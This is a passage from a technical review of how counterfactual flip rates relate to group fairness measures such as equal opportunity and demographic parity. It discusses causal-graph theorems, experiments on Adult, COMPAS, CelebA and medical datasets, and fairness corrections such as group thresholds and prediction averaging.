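The bound for equal opportunity can still hold despite such a difference if the difference comes only from selection into the data. Suppose that sex has no effect on earnings in the population, but that a survey reaches some combinations of sex and earnings more often than others. The survey then contains the wrong number of high-earning women, but those it contains are still representative of high-earning women. The equal opportunity difference remains within the flip rate among the qualified, while the demographic parity difference may not.

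Selection of this kind cannot plausibly explain the Adult data. If 30.4% of women were really high earners, the survey would have had to miss 72% of those high-earning women and nobody else to arrive at 10.9%. It is much more likely that sex affects earnings through pay, hours or occupation, in which case the bound doesn't hold.

### Three graphs that link flips to group measures

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) identified which group measure corresponds to counterfactual fairness under the causal graphs for three common ways bias enters a dataset.

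| Source of the bias | Example | Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error: group affects the recorded label but not the true one | Race affects whether police and prosecutors pursue a crime, but not who commits one | Demographic parity |
| Selection on label: group and label affect who enters the data | Disease and socioeconomic status both affect who has laboratory tests | Equalized odds |
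| Selection on predictors: group and features affect who enters the data | Financial records and group affect who becomes a bank's customer | Calibration |

Calibration here means that people who receive the same decision are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to.

A corollary covers equal opportunity, under the name "false negative error rate balance", by applying the test for equalized odds to qualified people only. A counterfactually fair classifier can use only features that the protected attribute does not affect. Equal opportunity is equivalent to counterfactual fairness if, among qualified people, those features are independent of group membership. Selection on label meets this condition, but the other two graphs do not.

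Under measurement error, the recorded label depends on both group and true conduct, so people with the same recorded label can differ in conduct across groups. The earlier example of two unequally policed groups fits this graph. The groups have equal acceptance rates, but measurement error creates a false gap in their true positive rates.

These equivalences depend on two assumptions. Anthis and Veitch call the association between group and label "purely spurious" if, once group is known, the only features that help predict the label are those that group does not affect. In symbols,

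$$Y \perp X \mid X_A^{\perp},\, A$$

where $X$ stands for all the features, $X_A^{\perp}$ for the part of them that the protected attribute $A$ does not affect, and $\perp$ between two terms for statistical independence. For sex in Adult, this would mean that any effect of sex on working hours or occupation has no bearing on income. That is implausible, and Anthis and Veitch leave such cases to future work.

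Inferring counterfactual fairness from a group measure also requires faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects never cancel exactly. The earlier example of a bank with offsetting flips violates this assumption, because the flips cancel out in the true positive rates. Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident, but an engineer who adjusts a classifier until its true positive rates match is producing it on purpose. The inference is therefore least safe for a classifier that someone has already corrected.

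Anthis and Veitch checked their results on Adult with an invented protected attribute. They assigned it to half the people at random and changed race to "Other" for 80% of that half, so that the attribute affected a feature. They then introduced each source of bias in turn. To build a counterfactually fair predictor, they trained an ordinary model that used the attribute, ran it with the attribute set to each value and averaged the two predictions. That average is counterfactually fair only if the association is purely spurious.

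| Bias introduced | Demographic parity difference (points) | Equalized odds difference (points) | Calibration difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.05 | 9.06 | −81.58 |
| Selection on label | 13.21 | −0.21 | 22.25 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.28 | 7.89 | 0.40 |

In each row, the measure predicted by the theory is close to zero and the other two are not. The same predictor was also more accurate than the ordinary model on unbiased data after measurement error (82.0% against 80.3%) and after selection on label (86.6% against 85.7%). After selection on predictors, the two models were equally accurate.

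Anthis and Veitch built the theorem's conditions into the data, so their experiment confirms that the theorem works when those conditions hold. It doesn't show that they hold for real sex or race in Adult. Anthis and Veitch also don't report the equal opportunity difference separately, though a zero gap in equalized odds would imply that this difference is zero too.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

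Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two conditions are practically equivalent. They assume that the background variables in a causal model are independent of the protected attribute. Under this assumption, a counterfactually fair classifier must satisfy demographic parity, for essentially the reason given by the bound above.

The argument for the converse starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. It defines a person's background variable $u$ as the output of that predictor, then defines a new predictor that returns $u$. Demographic parity makes $u$ independent of the group, and changing the group does not change $u$, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

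Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects this step. Silva was one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, and he objects that calling a number a background variable does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample gives each person two test scores, $X_1$ as a man and $X_0$ as a woman. Both follow bell curves, with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$ for group $a$, and they have correlation $\rho$. The predictor standardises each person's score within their own group:

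$$\frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

The standardised scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Whether a person's standardised score would be the same in the other group depends on $\rho$. If a bank accepts everyone above the average for their group, the causal flip rate is

$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

which is zero when $\rho = 1$, 14% when $\rho = 0.9$, 33% when $\rho = 0.5$ and 50% when $\rho = 0$. The demographic parity difference is zero every time. No experiment can measure $\rho$, because nobody takes the test both as a man and as a woman.

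Silva also describes cases in which counterfactual fairness holds without demographic parity. If a feature precedes the protected attribute and correlates with it, a classifier can use that feature without producing any flips, and the groups can still have different acceptance rates. He accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the special case where nothing confounds the attribute and all its effects count as unfair.

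The dispute over the converse depends on whether the causal model is fixed before anyone looks at the predictor. Rosenblatt and Witter state that they start with only a predictor and can build a causal model of their choice. Their theorem is correct under that assumption, but it provides little information about the people involved. An auditor who wants to know what would have happened to actual applicants cannot choose the causal model freely, so Silva is right about causal flip rates.

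Demographic parity can imply counterfactual fairness if the causal model is restrictive enough. Silva gives the equation $X = A + \varepsilon$, in which a person keeps the same $\varepsilon$ whatever the value of $A$. A linear predictor that satisfies demographic parity must then rely on $X - A$ alone, so it is counterfactually fair. If each person has a separate $\varepsilon$ for each value of $A$, the same predictor's output can flip when $A$ changes, yet no experiment could distinguish the two equations. The implication therefore depends on the assumed relationship between a person's features in one group and the same person's features in the other.

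Rosenblatt and Witter also tested two of the prediction methods proposed by Kusner and colleagues on the US law school data. Each produces no flips under its own causal model. One predicted grades from an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, and its predictions did not differ detectably by race and sex (p = 0.95). The other used the part of each student's earlier grades and test scores that race and sex did not explain, and its predictions differed clearly between groups (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁵).

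The clear difference doesn't contradict the bound. The unexplained parts of the scores varied by group, so the causal model's assumption that they were independent of race and sex was false. Silva similarly says that a predictor based on a misspecified model cannot count against the definition. An auditor can use the bound to check the model. If the demographic parity difference exceeds the causal flip rate by more than sampling error, either something confounds the attribute or the causal model is wrong.

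### A hidden attribute in face images

Experiments on photographs show that removing most of a classifier's counterfactual flips can leave its group gap in place. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of the person in each picture, and human annotators kept the 230 edited pictures they judged good enough. Counterfactual disparity is the percentage of these pictures for which the edit changes the prediction.

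One training method penalises a classifier for responding differently to the original and the edited picture. It reduced counterfactual disparity from 10.26 to 2.53, but the equalized odds difference rose from 47.10 to 51.01 points. That rise could be chance, because the equalized odds difference had a standard deviation across four training runs of 5.57 points for the ordinary classifier and 1.71 for the penalised one. There is much stronger evidence that cutting counterfactual disparity by three quarters did not eliminate the equalized odds difference.

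Jung and colleagues attribute the result to hair length. Hair length correlates with sex in these photographs, but the facial characteristics that the editing changes, such as a beard or jaw shape, don't cause it, so the edited picture keeps the original hair. A classifier can stop responding to the beard and rely more on hair length, which produces no flips when the sex is edited but still separates the groups. To check this, they edited hair length in 160 pictures.

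| Training | Flips when sex is edited | Flips when hair length is edited | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26% | 15.27% | 47.10 |
| Penalty for flips | 2.53% | 20.37% | 51.01 |
| Method by Jung and colleagues | 4.44% | 10.85% | 13.23 |

Their own method trains the classifier to imitate an ordinary model's average response to the two versions of each picture. It reduced reliance on hair length and removed most of the gap, but accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%. They also proved an upper bound on the equalized odds difference of a counterfactually fair classifier, assuming that sex does not affect the label. The bound is the largest change in the classifier's predictions that the hidden attribute can cause, averaged over the parts of the picture that depend on the label.

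The same experiments show that closing a group gap does not always remove flips. On LFW, a second face dataset, where the task was to recognise smiles, a method designed to equalise the groups reduced the equalized odds difference from 7.66 to 2.15 points but counterfactual disparity only from 18.06 to 16.07. Jung and colleagues say that such methods barely affect flips and take this as a sign that faithfulness fails. Their CelebA results do not fit this description well, because the same method more than halved the flips there, from 10.26 to 4.61.

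### Whether tabular data escape the problem

Jung and colleagues argue that tabular data rarely contain such a hidden attribute. Sex and race in a table usually stand for fixed genetic facts, they say, so nothing else in the data causes them and they cause everything that correlates with them. They cite Anthis and Veitch, and Rosenblatt and Witter, as evidence. But Anthis and Veitch assigned an invented attribute at random, and Rosenblatt and Witter tested two law school predictors, one of which had no flips under its own model but a clear group gap.

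Another flaw in the argument is that an attribute can be fixed at birth without causing every feature correlated with it. In Adult, the column most closely related to race is native country, and a person's race does not determine where they were born. In COMPAS, race does not cause age. If Black and white defendants differ in age, a classifier that uses age can treat the groups differently without any causal flips, much as the face classifier did with hair length.

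Selection creates hidden differences even for sex. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, accept that sex at birth is close to random in a whole population, but a dataset includes only some of that population. Adult includes only people with positive working hours and an income above 100 dollars, and two thirds of them are men. Some of those men might not have had paid work if they had been women, and would then not be in the data.

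Fawkes and colleagues tested whether sex could be unconfounded among the people in Adult. If it were, no woman could have had more than about a 48% chance of entering the data, whatever her features, because women enter at about 48% of the rate of men. But a woman in the survey who meets the rules on hours and income is certain to enter. So no causal model that treats sex as unconfounded can give the right counterfactuals for Adult. The test doesn't measure how wrong those counterfactuals are, so the resulting error in a flip rate could be small.

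They did not run the test for race because they considered the assumption unreasonable. A child's race correlates with the parents' education, income and neighbourhood, which affect almost everything recorded later. Whether these count as hidden attributes depends on what the auditor means by changing someone's race. Anthis and Veitch give the example of Bob, a Black defendant, and ask whether a white Bob would have had white parents and whether they would have raised him in the same neighbourhood. A classifier's use of neighbourhood can produce flips only if the neighbourhood changes along with Bob's race.

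Kusner and colleagues suggested that causes of a protected attribute, such as the mother's race, should normally be protected too. Fawkes and colleagues treat this as a requirement of counterfactual fairness, but Silva replies that it was only a suggestion. Protecting the mother's race would not remove the confounding anyway, because her race correlates with the circumstances of her own childhood.

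Most causal models in this literature assume that nothing confounds the protected attribute. Fawkes and colleagues proved that when such a model is fitted to a dataset, any predictor that is counterfactually fair under the model also satisfies demographic parity on that dataset. If an auditor uses such a model on the Adult dataset and finds no counterfactual flips and no demographic parity difference, the second result is not independent evidence, because the model's assumptions guarantee that it follows from the first.

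## What comparisons across classifiers have found

The equal opportunity difference and counterfactual flip rates are mathematically related only under assumptions that real datasets rarely meet, so how closely they agree in practice has to be measured. This requires computing both for the same classifiers, which very few studies do.

### Recent studies rarely report both

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly report one of the two measures, or measures similar to them. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) reports equal opportunity and demographic parity gaps for Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, but no flip rate. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) applies three group measures, including equal opportunity, to logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks, and also reports no flip rate. It fits a classifier to each of many 1,000-row samples and finds that the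 group measures vary widely between samples.

*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) comes closest to this comparison. It studies vertical federated learning, in which organisations that hold different columns of data about the same people train a model together. It reports a flip rate alongside the demographic parity and equalized odds differences. The equalized odds difference is an upper limit on the equal opportunity difference but does not determine its value. One experiment uses US census data with race as the protected attribute, divided into up to nine groups. The classifier does not receive race as an input, and the flip test draws one other race at random for each person.

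Other recent work uses "flip" for something other than a prediction that changes with a person's group. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) evaluates TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data, and reports a "flip consistency rate". The researchers added an artificial feature that predicted the label in training, reversed its relation to the label in the test data, and counted the predictions that stayed the same, without changing anyone's sex or race. On heart disease data, 87% of TabPFN's predictions and 51% of logistic regression's stayed the same, while their equalized odds differences were almost equal, at 0.10 and 0.11. Dai and colleagues use "flip probability" for disagreement between models. Morla and colleagues do change the group and also compare rates of positive decisions, but they test language-model agents, not tabular classifiers.

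### Ten classifiers without the protected attribute

An older study comes closer to a direct comparison. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, trained ten unaware models on each of four datasets. Seven were ordinary classifiers, and three had a fairness constraint built into their training.

The datasets were Adult, a reduced version of Adult, German Credit and Crime. The reduced version omits sex, race, age, marital status and every feature closely correlated with them, leaving six features, such as education and weekly hours. Crime describes 1,994 areas of the United States, and the task is to predict which have less violent crime than the median. Its protected attribute labels each area "white" or "others" according to the race linked to most of its recorded crimes, so results on this dataset show how classifiers treat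 areas rather than people.

All ten are unaware models, so their column-swap flip rate is zero. But Cornacchia and colleagues report absolute equal opportunity differences of 2 to 25 percentage points on Adult and 14 to 40 on Crime. Some of this is noise. On Adult, the seven ordinary classifiers all have gaps below 8 points, which is about the margin of error for a test set of that size. The Crime test set has 200 rows, and only about 15 of them are low-crime areas in the "others" group, so changing the decision for one of those areas moves the gap by almost 7 points. Even so, the largest gaps on Crime are too wide for chance to explain.

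To look for discrimination through proxy features, Cornacchia and colleagues devised a measure called counterfactual flips, or CFlips. It works in three steps:

1. Take a person whom the model rejects.
2. Alter the person's features until the model accepts, and repeat this until there are 100 accepted versions.
3. Give each version to a second classifier, which predicts the person's group from the same features.

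The CFlips value is the share of accepted versions that the second classifier assigns to the other group. For a rejected person $x$ in group $s$, with accepted versions $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and second classifier $g$,

$$\mathrm{CFlips}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[g(c_i) \neq s\right]$$

If a rejected woman gets the loan only in versions that look male to the second classifier, her value is 100%. The study averages these values over the rejected people in each group and reports the gap between the two averages. A large gap means people in one group have to look like the other group to be accepted much more than the reverse.

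CFlips measures how often the changes that reverse a person's decision also change the group that the second classifier predicts for them, whereas an ordinary flip rate measures how often changing the group changes the decision. CFlips can be high even when the equal opportunity difference is zero. Suppose a bank accepts everyone above one income threshold, and men earn more than women. A rejected woman needs a higher income to be accepted, and that income makes the second classifier predict that she is a man. The equal opportunity difference is still zero if everyone who would repay already earns enough to be accepted, because the true positive rate is then 100% for both men and women.

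Each cell in the table gives the equal opportunity difference, then the CFlips gap, both as absolute values in percentage points. The protected attribute is sex in every dataset except Crime.

| Model | Adult | Reduced Adult | Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.5 / 67 | 7.0 / 40 | 32.9 / 82 | 14 / 12 |
| Decision tree | 7.6 / 70 | 4.9 / 40 | 40.4 / 73 | 5 / 22 |
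| Support vector machine | 6.4 / 74 | 3.5 / 18 | 38.4 / 79 | 3 / 39 |
| LightGBM | 3.8 / 71 | 4.7 / 56 | 28.2 / 78 | 19 / 4 |
| XGBoost | 6.4 / 70 | 4.0 / 69 | 29.4 / 79 | 4 / 8 |
| Random forest | 2.2 / 73 | 7.0 / 71 | 28.2 / 70 | 8 / 15 |
| Neural network | 5.3 / 71 | 1.7 / 92 | 32.9 / 76 | 3 / 29 |
| LFERM (fairness constraint) | 1.9 / 32 | 1.8 / 40 | 29.4 / 69 | 2 / 24 |
| Adversarial debiasing (fairness constraint) | 14.0 / 8 | 3.3 / 33 | 18.8 / 74 | 22 / 18 |
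| FairC (fairness constraint) | 24.5 / 39 | 5.3 / 80 | 13.7 / 27 | 5 / 24 |

On the full Adult data, the seven ordinary classifiers have small equal opportunity differences but CFlips gaps of around 70 points. The relationship column probably contributes to these gaps. Cornacchia and colleagues say they removed only sex and marital status from this version, which would leave the entries "husband" and "wife". If an altered record is accepted because its entry changed to "husband", almost any second classifier will classify it as male.

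The two measures also move in opposite directions for individual models. Removing the features related to sex reduced the neural network's equal opportunity difference from 5.3 to 1.7 points, the smallest in its column, but increased its CFlips gap from 71 to 92 points, the largest in the table.

Cornacchia and colleagues also used the altered records to identify features that act as proxies. For each feature, they correlated the size of the change with the change in the second classifier's estimated probability that the person is a man. In reduced Adult, longer working hours were associated with an increase in that probability, and a move into clerical work with a decrease. Auditors can use these correlations to identify proxy features that neither the equal opportunity difference nor a column swap would single out.

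### Whether the two gaps rank models alike

Cornacchia and colleagues did not test whether a model with a large equal opportunity difference also tends to have a large CFlips gap, but a Spearman rank correlation can be calculated from their published values. It ranks the models by each measure and compares the two rankings. The correlation is +1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated.

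The result may depend on how the software altered the rejected records. Its genetic algorithm builds new combinations of features, while its KDtree strategy searches the dataset for similar real people whom the model accepts.

| Dataset | Genetic, ten models | KDtree, ten models | Genetic, seven ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.30 | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Reduced Adult | +0.18 | −0.37 | −0.07 |
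| Crime | +0.48 | +0.28 | +0.20 |
| German Credit | −0.69 | +0.12 | −0.77 |

These correlations are very imprecise. With only ten models, two unrelated measures would typically show a correlation about 0.33 away from zero by chance, and only correlations beyond about ±0.65 are significant at the 5% level. These figures assume that the ten models are independent, but the models share training and test data.

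Of the eight correlations for ten models, only the −0.69 on German Credit passes that threshold. If the two measures were unrelated, eight independent tests would still produce at least one such result about a third of the time. The negative correlation also disappears when the accepted records come from real people, even though the models and their equal opportunity differences are the same.

German Credit is a poor test for other reasons. Its sex column mixes single men with women, and the second classifier predicted that column correctly for 69% of the test rows, no better than guessing "man" every time. For the neural network and LFERM, none of the altered records of people coded as women changed group, so the CFlips gaps of 29 and 24 points must come from men whose altered records looked female. Ranking by the unsigned gap makes these models appear more biased against women than a model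 with no gap, even though their flips point the other way.

The second classifier is much better on Adult and Crime, with accuracies of 85% and 95%, and replacing it with a random forest or a neural network barely changed most of the CFlips gaps. The correlations between the two measures on these datasets are weak and have opposite signs. Excluding the three models with a fairness constraint lowers the positive correlation on Crime from 0.48 to 0.20. The data therefore do not support using either measure to predict how models would rank on the other, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

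### Heart disease and cardiac surgery

Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues (2024) report true positive rates and a flip rate for the same models in *The Matrix Reloaded*, though on medical data. Their flip rate, which they call the switch rate, is matched because they construct a counterpart in the other group for each patient.

The construction keeps a patient's label and preserves their rank within their group. If a woman's testosterone level is in the top quarter for women with her label, her male counterpart gets a level from the top quarter for men with that label. A yes-or-no entry changes if it is at least 50 percentage points more common in one group than in the other. Impossible entries, such as pregnancy in a man, always change. An analyst can limit the changes to features that plausibly depend on the group.

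The first model predicts coronary artery disease from a public dataset with usable records for 581 patients. Its true positive rate, the share of ill patients it detects, was 87.3% for men and 72.7% for women, an equal opportunity difference of 14.6 points. Changing patients' sex in the data flipped 35.6% of predictions.

Pinto and colleagues then built the counterparts with the neural-network method of Black and colleagues, and only 21.3% of the same model's predictions flipped. The network's counterparts stayed closer to the original records. Pinto and colleagues count it as a flaw that the network never changed one electrocardiogram reading that is a more reliable sign of risk in men than in women.

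The two counterfactual methods agree on the direction of the disparity. Changing men's sex to female in the data removed 54.0% of the model's disease predictions for them under the first method and 31.7% under the second, while the reverse change removed none of the predictions for women. Both the flips and the equal opportunity difference indicate that the model detects the disease more readily in men.

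The second model is a random forest that predicts complications after heart surgery. The attribute is smoking, which the model does not receive as an input. The model detected 74.6% of complications among non-smokers and 71.4% among smokers, a difference of only 3.2 points. The flip rate was 10.4%. Because 88% of the smokers were men, turning smokers into non-smokers had also changed features related to sex rather than smoking. When Pinto and colleagues removed the link between smoking and sex and rebuilt the counterparts, the flip rate rose from 10.4% to 14.6% overall and from 14.6% to 28.8% among smokers.

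The counterparts keep their labels, so the published rates can also be used to calculate how often the model would detect the condition in the counterparts. In the table, "first" and "second" refer to each study's two ways of building counterparts, in the order given above.

| Patients with the condition | Actual detection rate | As counterparts, first method | As counterparts, second method | Actual rate in the other group |
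|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, as men | 73% | 96% | 93% | 87% |
| Men, as women | 87% | 43% | 68% | 73% |
| Smokers, as non-smokers | 71% | 88% | 90% | 75% |
| Non-smokers, as smokers | 75% | 65% | 67% | 71% |

If the counterparts had the same features as real patients in the other group, the last column would match the two before it. Instead, all of the counterparts overshoot. The overshoot is largest for men turned into women by the first method. The model would detect the disease in 43% of them, compared with 73% of the real women who have it.

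One likely reason is that the first method adjusts each numeric feature separately, which can produce combinations that few real patients have. Limiting the changes to plausible features also keeps the counterparts from fully matching the other group, but that alone would more likely leave them between the two groups than beyond the second. The network's counterparts come within 6 points of the real rates for both sexes, so its flip rate of 21.3% is probably the better estimate for heart disease.

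The overshoot matters most for the surgery model. Changing smokers who had complications to non-smokers would raise their detection rate by 17 or 19 points, but the actual difference between the groups is 3 points. Pinto and colleagues argue that their measures can reveal biases that group measures miss, and this could be an example. But the flips may also come from counterparts that don't resemble any real non-smoker.

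The heart disease figures also seem to count some patients more than once. The percentages for women are consistent with 150 predictions, 55 of them for women with the disease. Together with the percentages for men, they imply about 870 predictions, or 1.5 times the number of patients. Even if all 55 predictions were for different women, the difference of 14.6 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

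### A hiring audit that changes three attributes at once

Barach's August 2026 audit is more recent and uses standard datasets. It defines the equal opportunity difference in its methods but reports no values for it and no true positive rates, so readers can compare its flip rates only with demographic parity differences.

On COMPAS, splitting the gap into flips and a composition gap showed that few decisions flipped, even though the gap was large. On Adult, the flip rate was 8.0% and the difference by sex was 17.0 points. But the audit set every record to male, white and under 40 at the same time, and most of the flips probably have nothing to do with sex.

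Nearly nine in ten flips went from acceptance to rejection. The rest, which Barach calls harmed decisions, went from rejection to acceptance. The published ratios imply that the acceptance rate rose from about 1.4% to 3.6% for women and fell from about 18% to 8% for men. A man's record can change only in race and age. Setting race to white would not lower scores in a model that favours white people, so the drop for men must come from the change in age. People over 40 tend to earn more than younger people, and the model had evidently learned this.

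Most of the flips show an advantage for older people, but an auditor who saw only the 8.0% might conclude that the model often rejects people because of their sex or race. Changing one attribute at a time would have separated the effects.

Barach also tested whether group membership predicts which decisions flip. Ranking people by whether they belonged to a disadvantaged group placed a flipped decision above an unflipped one 67% of the time on Adult and 71% on COMPAS, compared with 50% for guessing. To find half of the harmed decisions on Adult, a reviewer who prioritised disadvantaged groups would have to check 32% of all decisions, compared with 1% for a reviewer who started with the largest changes in score. This comparison is partly circular, since the change in score also determines whether a decision flips, but it shows that even a large gap between groups gives a reviewer little help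 in finding the individuals whose decisions depend on the protected attribute.

### Studies of many measures at once

Two studies from 2021 compared fairness measures on a larger scale, but neither included a flip rate. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, calculated 26 measures for classifiers on seven datasets. They used an ordinary logistic regression and two fairness corrections, and trained each 25 times on different splits of the data. They then grouped the measures by how strongly their values were rank-correlated, ignoring the sign of the correlation.

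The measures fell into seven clusters. The equal opportunity difference is in a cluster with seven other measures, including the demographic parity difference and the gap in false positive rates. Another of these, the gap in false negative rates, is the equal opportunity difference with its sign reversed.

A separate cluster, labelled "individual fairness", contains the generalized entropy index, the Theil index and the coefficient of variation. All three measure how unequally a classifier's benefits are spread over people, like the index that Speicher and colleagues used. None of them involves changing anyone's group, or even knowing it. The separation of the two clusters is therefore evidence that equal opportunity differs from inequality of benefits, but it is not evidence about flip rates.

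Majumder and colleagues also used each measure to label models fair or unfair. For measures whose ideal value is zero, they followed AIF360 and labelled a model fair if the measure lay between −0.1 and 0.1. The table gives these labels for the ordinary logistic regression.

| Measure | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit | Heart | Bank | Student | Titanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | unfair | unfair | fair | unfair | unfair | fair | unfair |
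| Demographic parity difference | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair | fair | unfair |
| Theil index | unfair | unfair | fair | unfair | unfair | fair | unfair |
| Generalized entropy index | fair | unfair | fair | fair | fair | fair | unfair |
| Coefficient of variation | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair |

The equal opportunity difference and the Theil index have the same pass-or-fail result on all seven datasets, although they belong to different clusters and the Theil index does not use sex or race. The generalized entropy index and the coefficient of variation have different results on five of the seven, although the second is twice the square root of the first and so always ranks models in the same order. Both findings come from applying the same cut-off of 0.1 to measures on different scales. When auditors conclude that two measures agree because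 both pass, or conflict because only one does, the conclusion may reflect only the choice of cut-offs.

Majumder and colleagues also advise that an analysis may leave out the individual fairness measures, because their values barely changed between training runs. On COMPAS, the middle half of the 25 values for the entropy index spanned 0.001, compared with 0.087 for the equal opportunity difference. This reasoning is weak because a measure that hardly varies between samples of the same data may just be precise, as flip rates often are.

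Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) estimated correlations among 16 group measures and explicitly left out individual and causal ones. They trained 1,000 classifiers on samples with randomly varied shares of each group and label, calculated every measure for every classifier, and repeated the procedure 30 times. They did this for five types of model on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing.

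The correlations depended on the dataset and the type of model. They were generally weaker for neural networks than for simpler models such as logistic regression, so a relationship between two measures in one audit may not hold in another. The study excluded only classifiers with an accuracy below 50%. On Adult, predicting a low income for everyone is 76% accurate, so the correlations there may partly describe classifiers that nobody would use.

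A false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so the difference in false negative rates always has the same size as the equal opportunity difference and the opposite sign. Anahideh and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between the two measures and warn that improving one will worsen the other, but the correlation comes from the opposite signs, and closing one gap also closes the other.

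The sampling method would suit the missing comparison well. An auditor could add a column-swap flip rate and a matched flip rate, then run the same procedure with models that receive the protected attribute. The chance error in a rank correlation would shrink from about 0.33 with ten classifiers to about 0.03 with 1,000.

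## Measuring again after a fairness correction

A fairness correction changes a classifier to improve one measure, and an auditor can see whether the other also improves by computing both before and after. The auditor can predict much of the result by splitting the equal opportunity difference into a net flip effect and a composition gap. If a correction stops all column-swap flips, the remaining difference is the composition gap. If a correction instead brings the difference to zero while the men's rule still has a composition gap of 10 points, at least 10% of qualified women must flip, because only flips can offset that gap. Both measures can be zero only if the composition gap is also zero, which usually requires the classifier to use the other features differently.

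### Removing the protected attribute

Many engineers begin by deleting the column for sex or race and retraining the classifier. The column-swap flip rate drops to zero, and the whole equal opportunity difference becomes a composition gap. That gap may be larger than before, because the new classifier can give more weight to proxy features. For example, deleting race from the red-car insurance model creates both an equal opportunity difference and causal flips.

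In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) measured the fairness gaps such models leave on real data. They built 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey by combining five prediction problems, three protected attributes (sex, race and age) and eight states. Six uncorrected models, from logistic regression to recent pretrained networks, made predictions without seeing the person's protected attribute. Their average equal opportunity differences were all between 9.3 and 10.0 points.

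Chance accounts for part of this, because the gaps are absolute values. With 375 qualified people in each group, a classifier with no true gap would still have a measured gap of about 3 points on average.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method changes the score each group needs for acceptance without changing the trained model. Equal opportunity requires only one rate to match across groups, so one threshold per group is enough, as in the earlier example of a bank that lowered its income threshold for women.

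If a model's scores ignore sex, setting separate thresholds for men and women makes the decision depend on sex for everyone whose score lies between the two. The column-swap flip rate then rises from zero to the share of people in that range. If the model instead subtracts five points from every woman's score, lowering the women's threshold by five points cancels the penalty, and no decision flips any more. Group thresholds can therefore remove flips when the model's direct use of sex causes the gap, but add them when the gap comes from other features.

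Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and one threshold per group can rarely match both rates. The method then uses two thresholds per group and a lottery. It rejects people below the lower threshold $t_0$, accepts people above the upper threshold $t_1$, and accepts those in between with a fixed probability $p$. The true positive rate becomes

$$\mathrm{TPR} = p\,\mathrm{TPR}(t_0) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR}(t_1)$$

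and the false positive rate mixes in the same way. Suppose the lower threshold alone would accept 90% of qualified people and 40% of unqualified ones, and the upper threshold 70% and 20%. A lottery with $p = 0.5$ gives rates of 80% and 30%. No lottery can make a group's scores more accurate, so every group ends up with rates that the group with the least accurate scores can reach.

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examined this lottery on US credit scores from 2003. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as one with 25. Black applicants in the lottery had a 97.2% chance. No score gave a white applicant a 97.2% chance or a Black applicant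 a 50% chance.

The COMPAS data gave a similar result. White men with scores from 24 to 41 all had an 11.6% chance of a high-risk label, although those at the top of the range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom.

As a remedy, Small and colleagues replace the fixed probability with a curve that rises continuously from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. In one version, two straight lines meet at height $p$ at the score

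$$\tau = t_0 + (1-p)(t_1 - t_0)$$

which keeps the average probability over the range at $p$. That average counts every score equally, not every applicant, so each type of curve needs its own thresholds and its own $p$ to equalize the error rates.

The curves performed about as well as the lottery. With thresholds chosen only for accuracy, the gap in equalized odds was 0.28 for credit scores and 0.148 for COMPAS. Both the lottery and the curves brought it below 0.001, and their accuracies differed by less than 0.03 percentage points. Some of the curves are steep, though. With straight lines, one more point of credit score can raise a white applicant's chance of a loan by as much as 4.4 percentage points and a Black applicant's by as much as 22.2.

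The remedy smooths out jumps between similar people in the same group, but it doesn't prevent flips. Small and colleagues don't count two versions of a person as similar if their groups differ, and each group keeps its own curve. Changing an applicant's race therefore still changes their chance of a loan at most of the scores between the thresholds. The curves do ensure that any chance available to one group is available to the others at some score, which Small and colleagues call equalised individual odds. However, applicants in one group may need a higher score than those in another to get the same chance.

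### Averaging the predictions for both groups

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a correction that stops flips without retraining the model. They run it twice on each record, once with each value of the protected attribute, and average the two scores:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f(x,0) + f(x,1)\right)$$

If a woman's score is 0.46 and would be 0.56 with the entry "man", averaging the two gives her a new score of 0.51. A man with otherwise identical features also gets 0.51, so the column-swap flip rate is zero, and the bank does not need to know an applicant's sex. Averaging leaves the other features unchanged, so it prevents causal flips only under the assumptions of Anthis and Veitch, who used it in their experiment on the Adult dataset.

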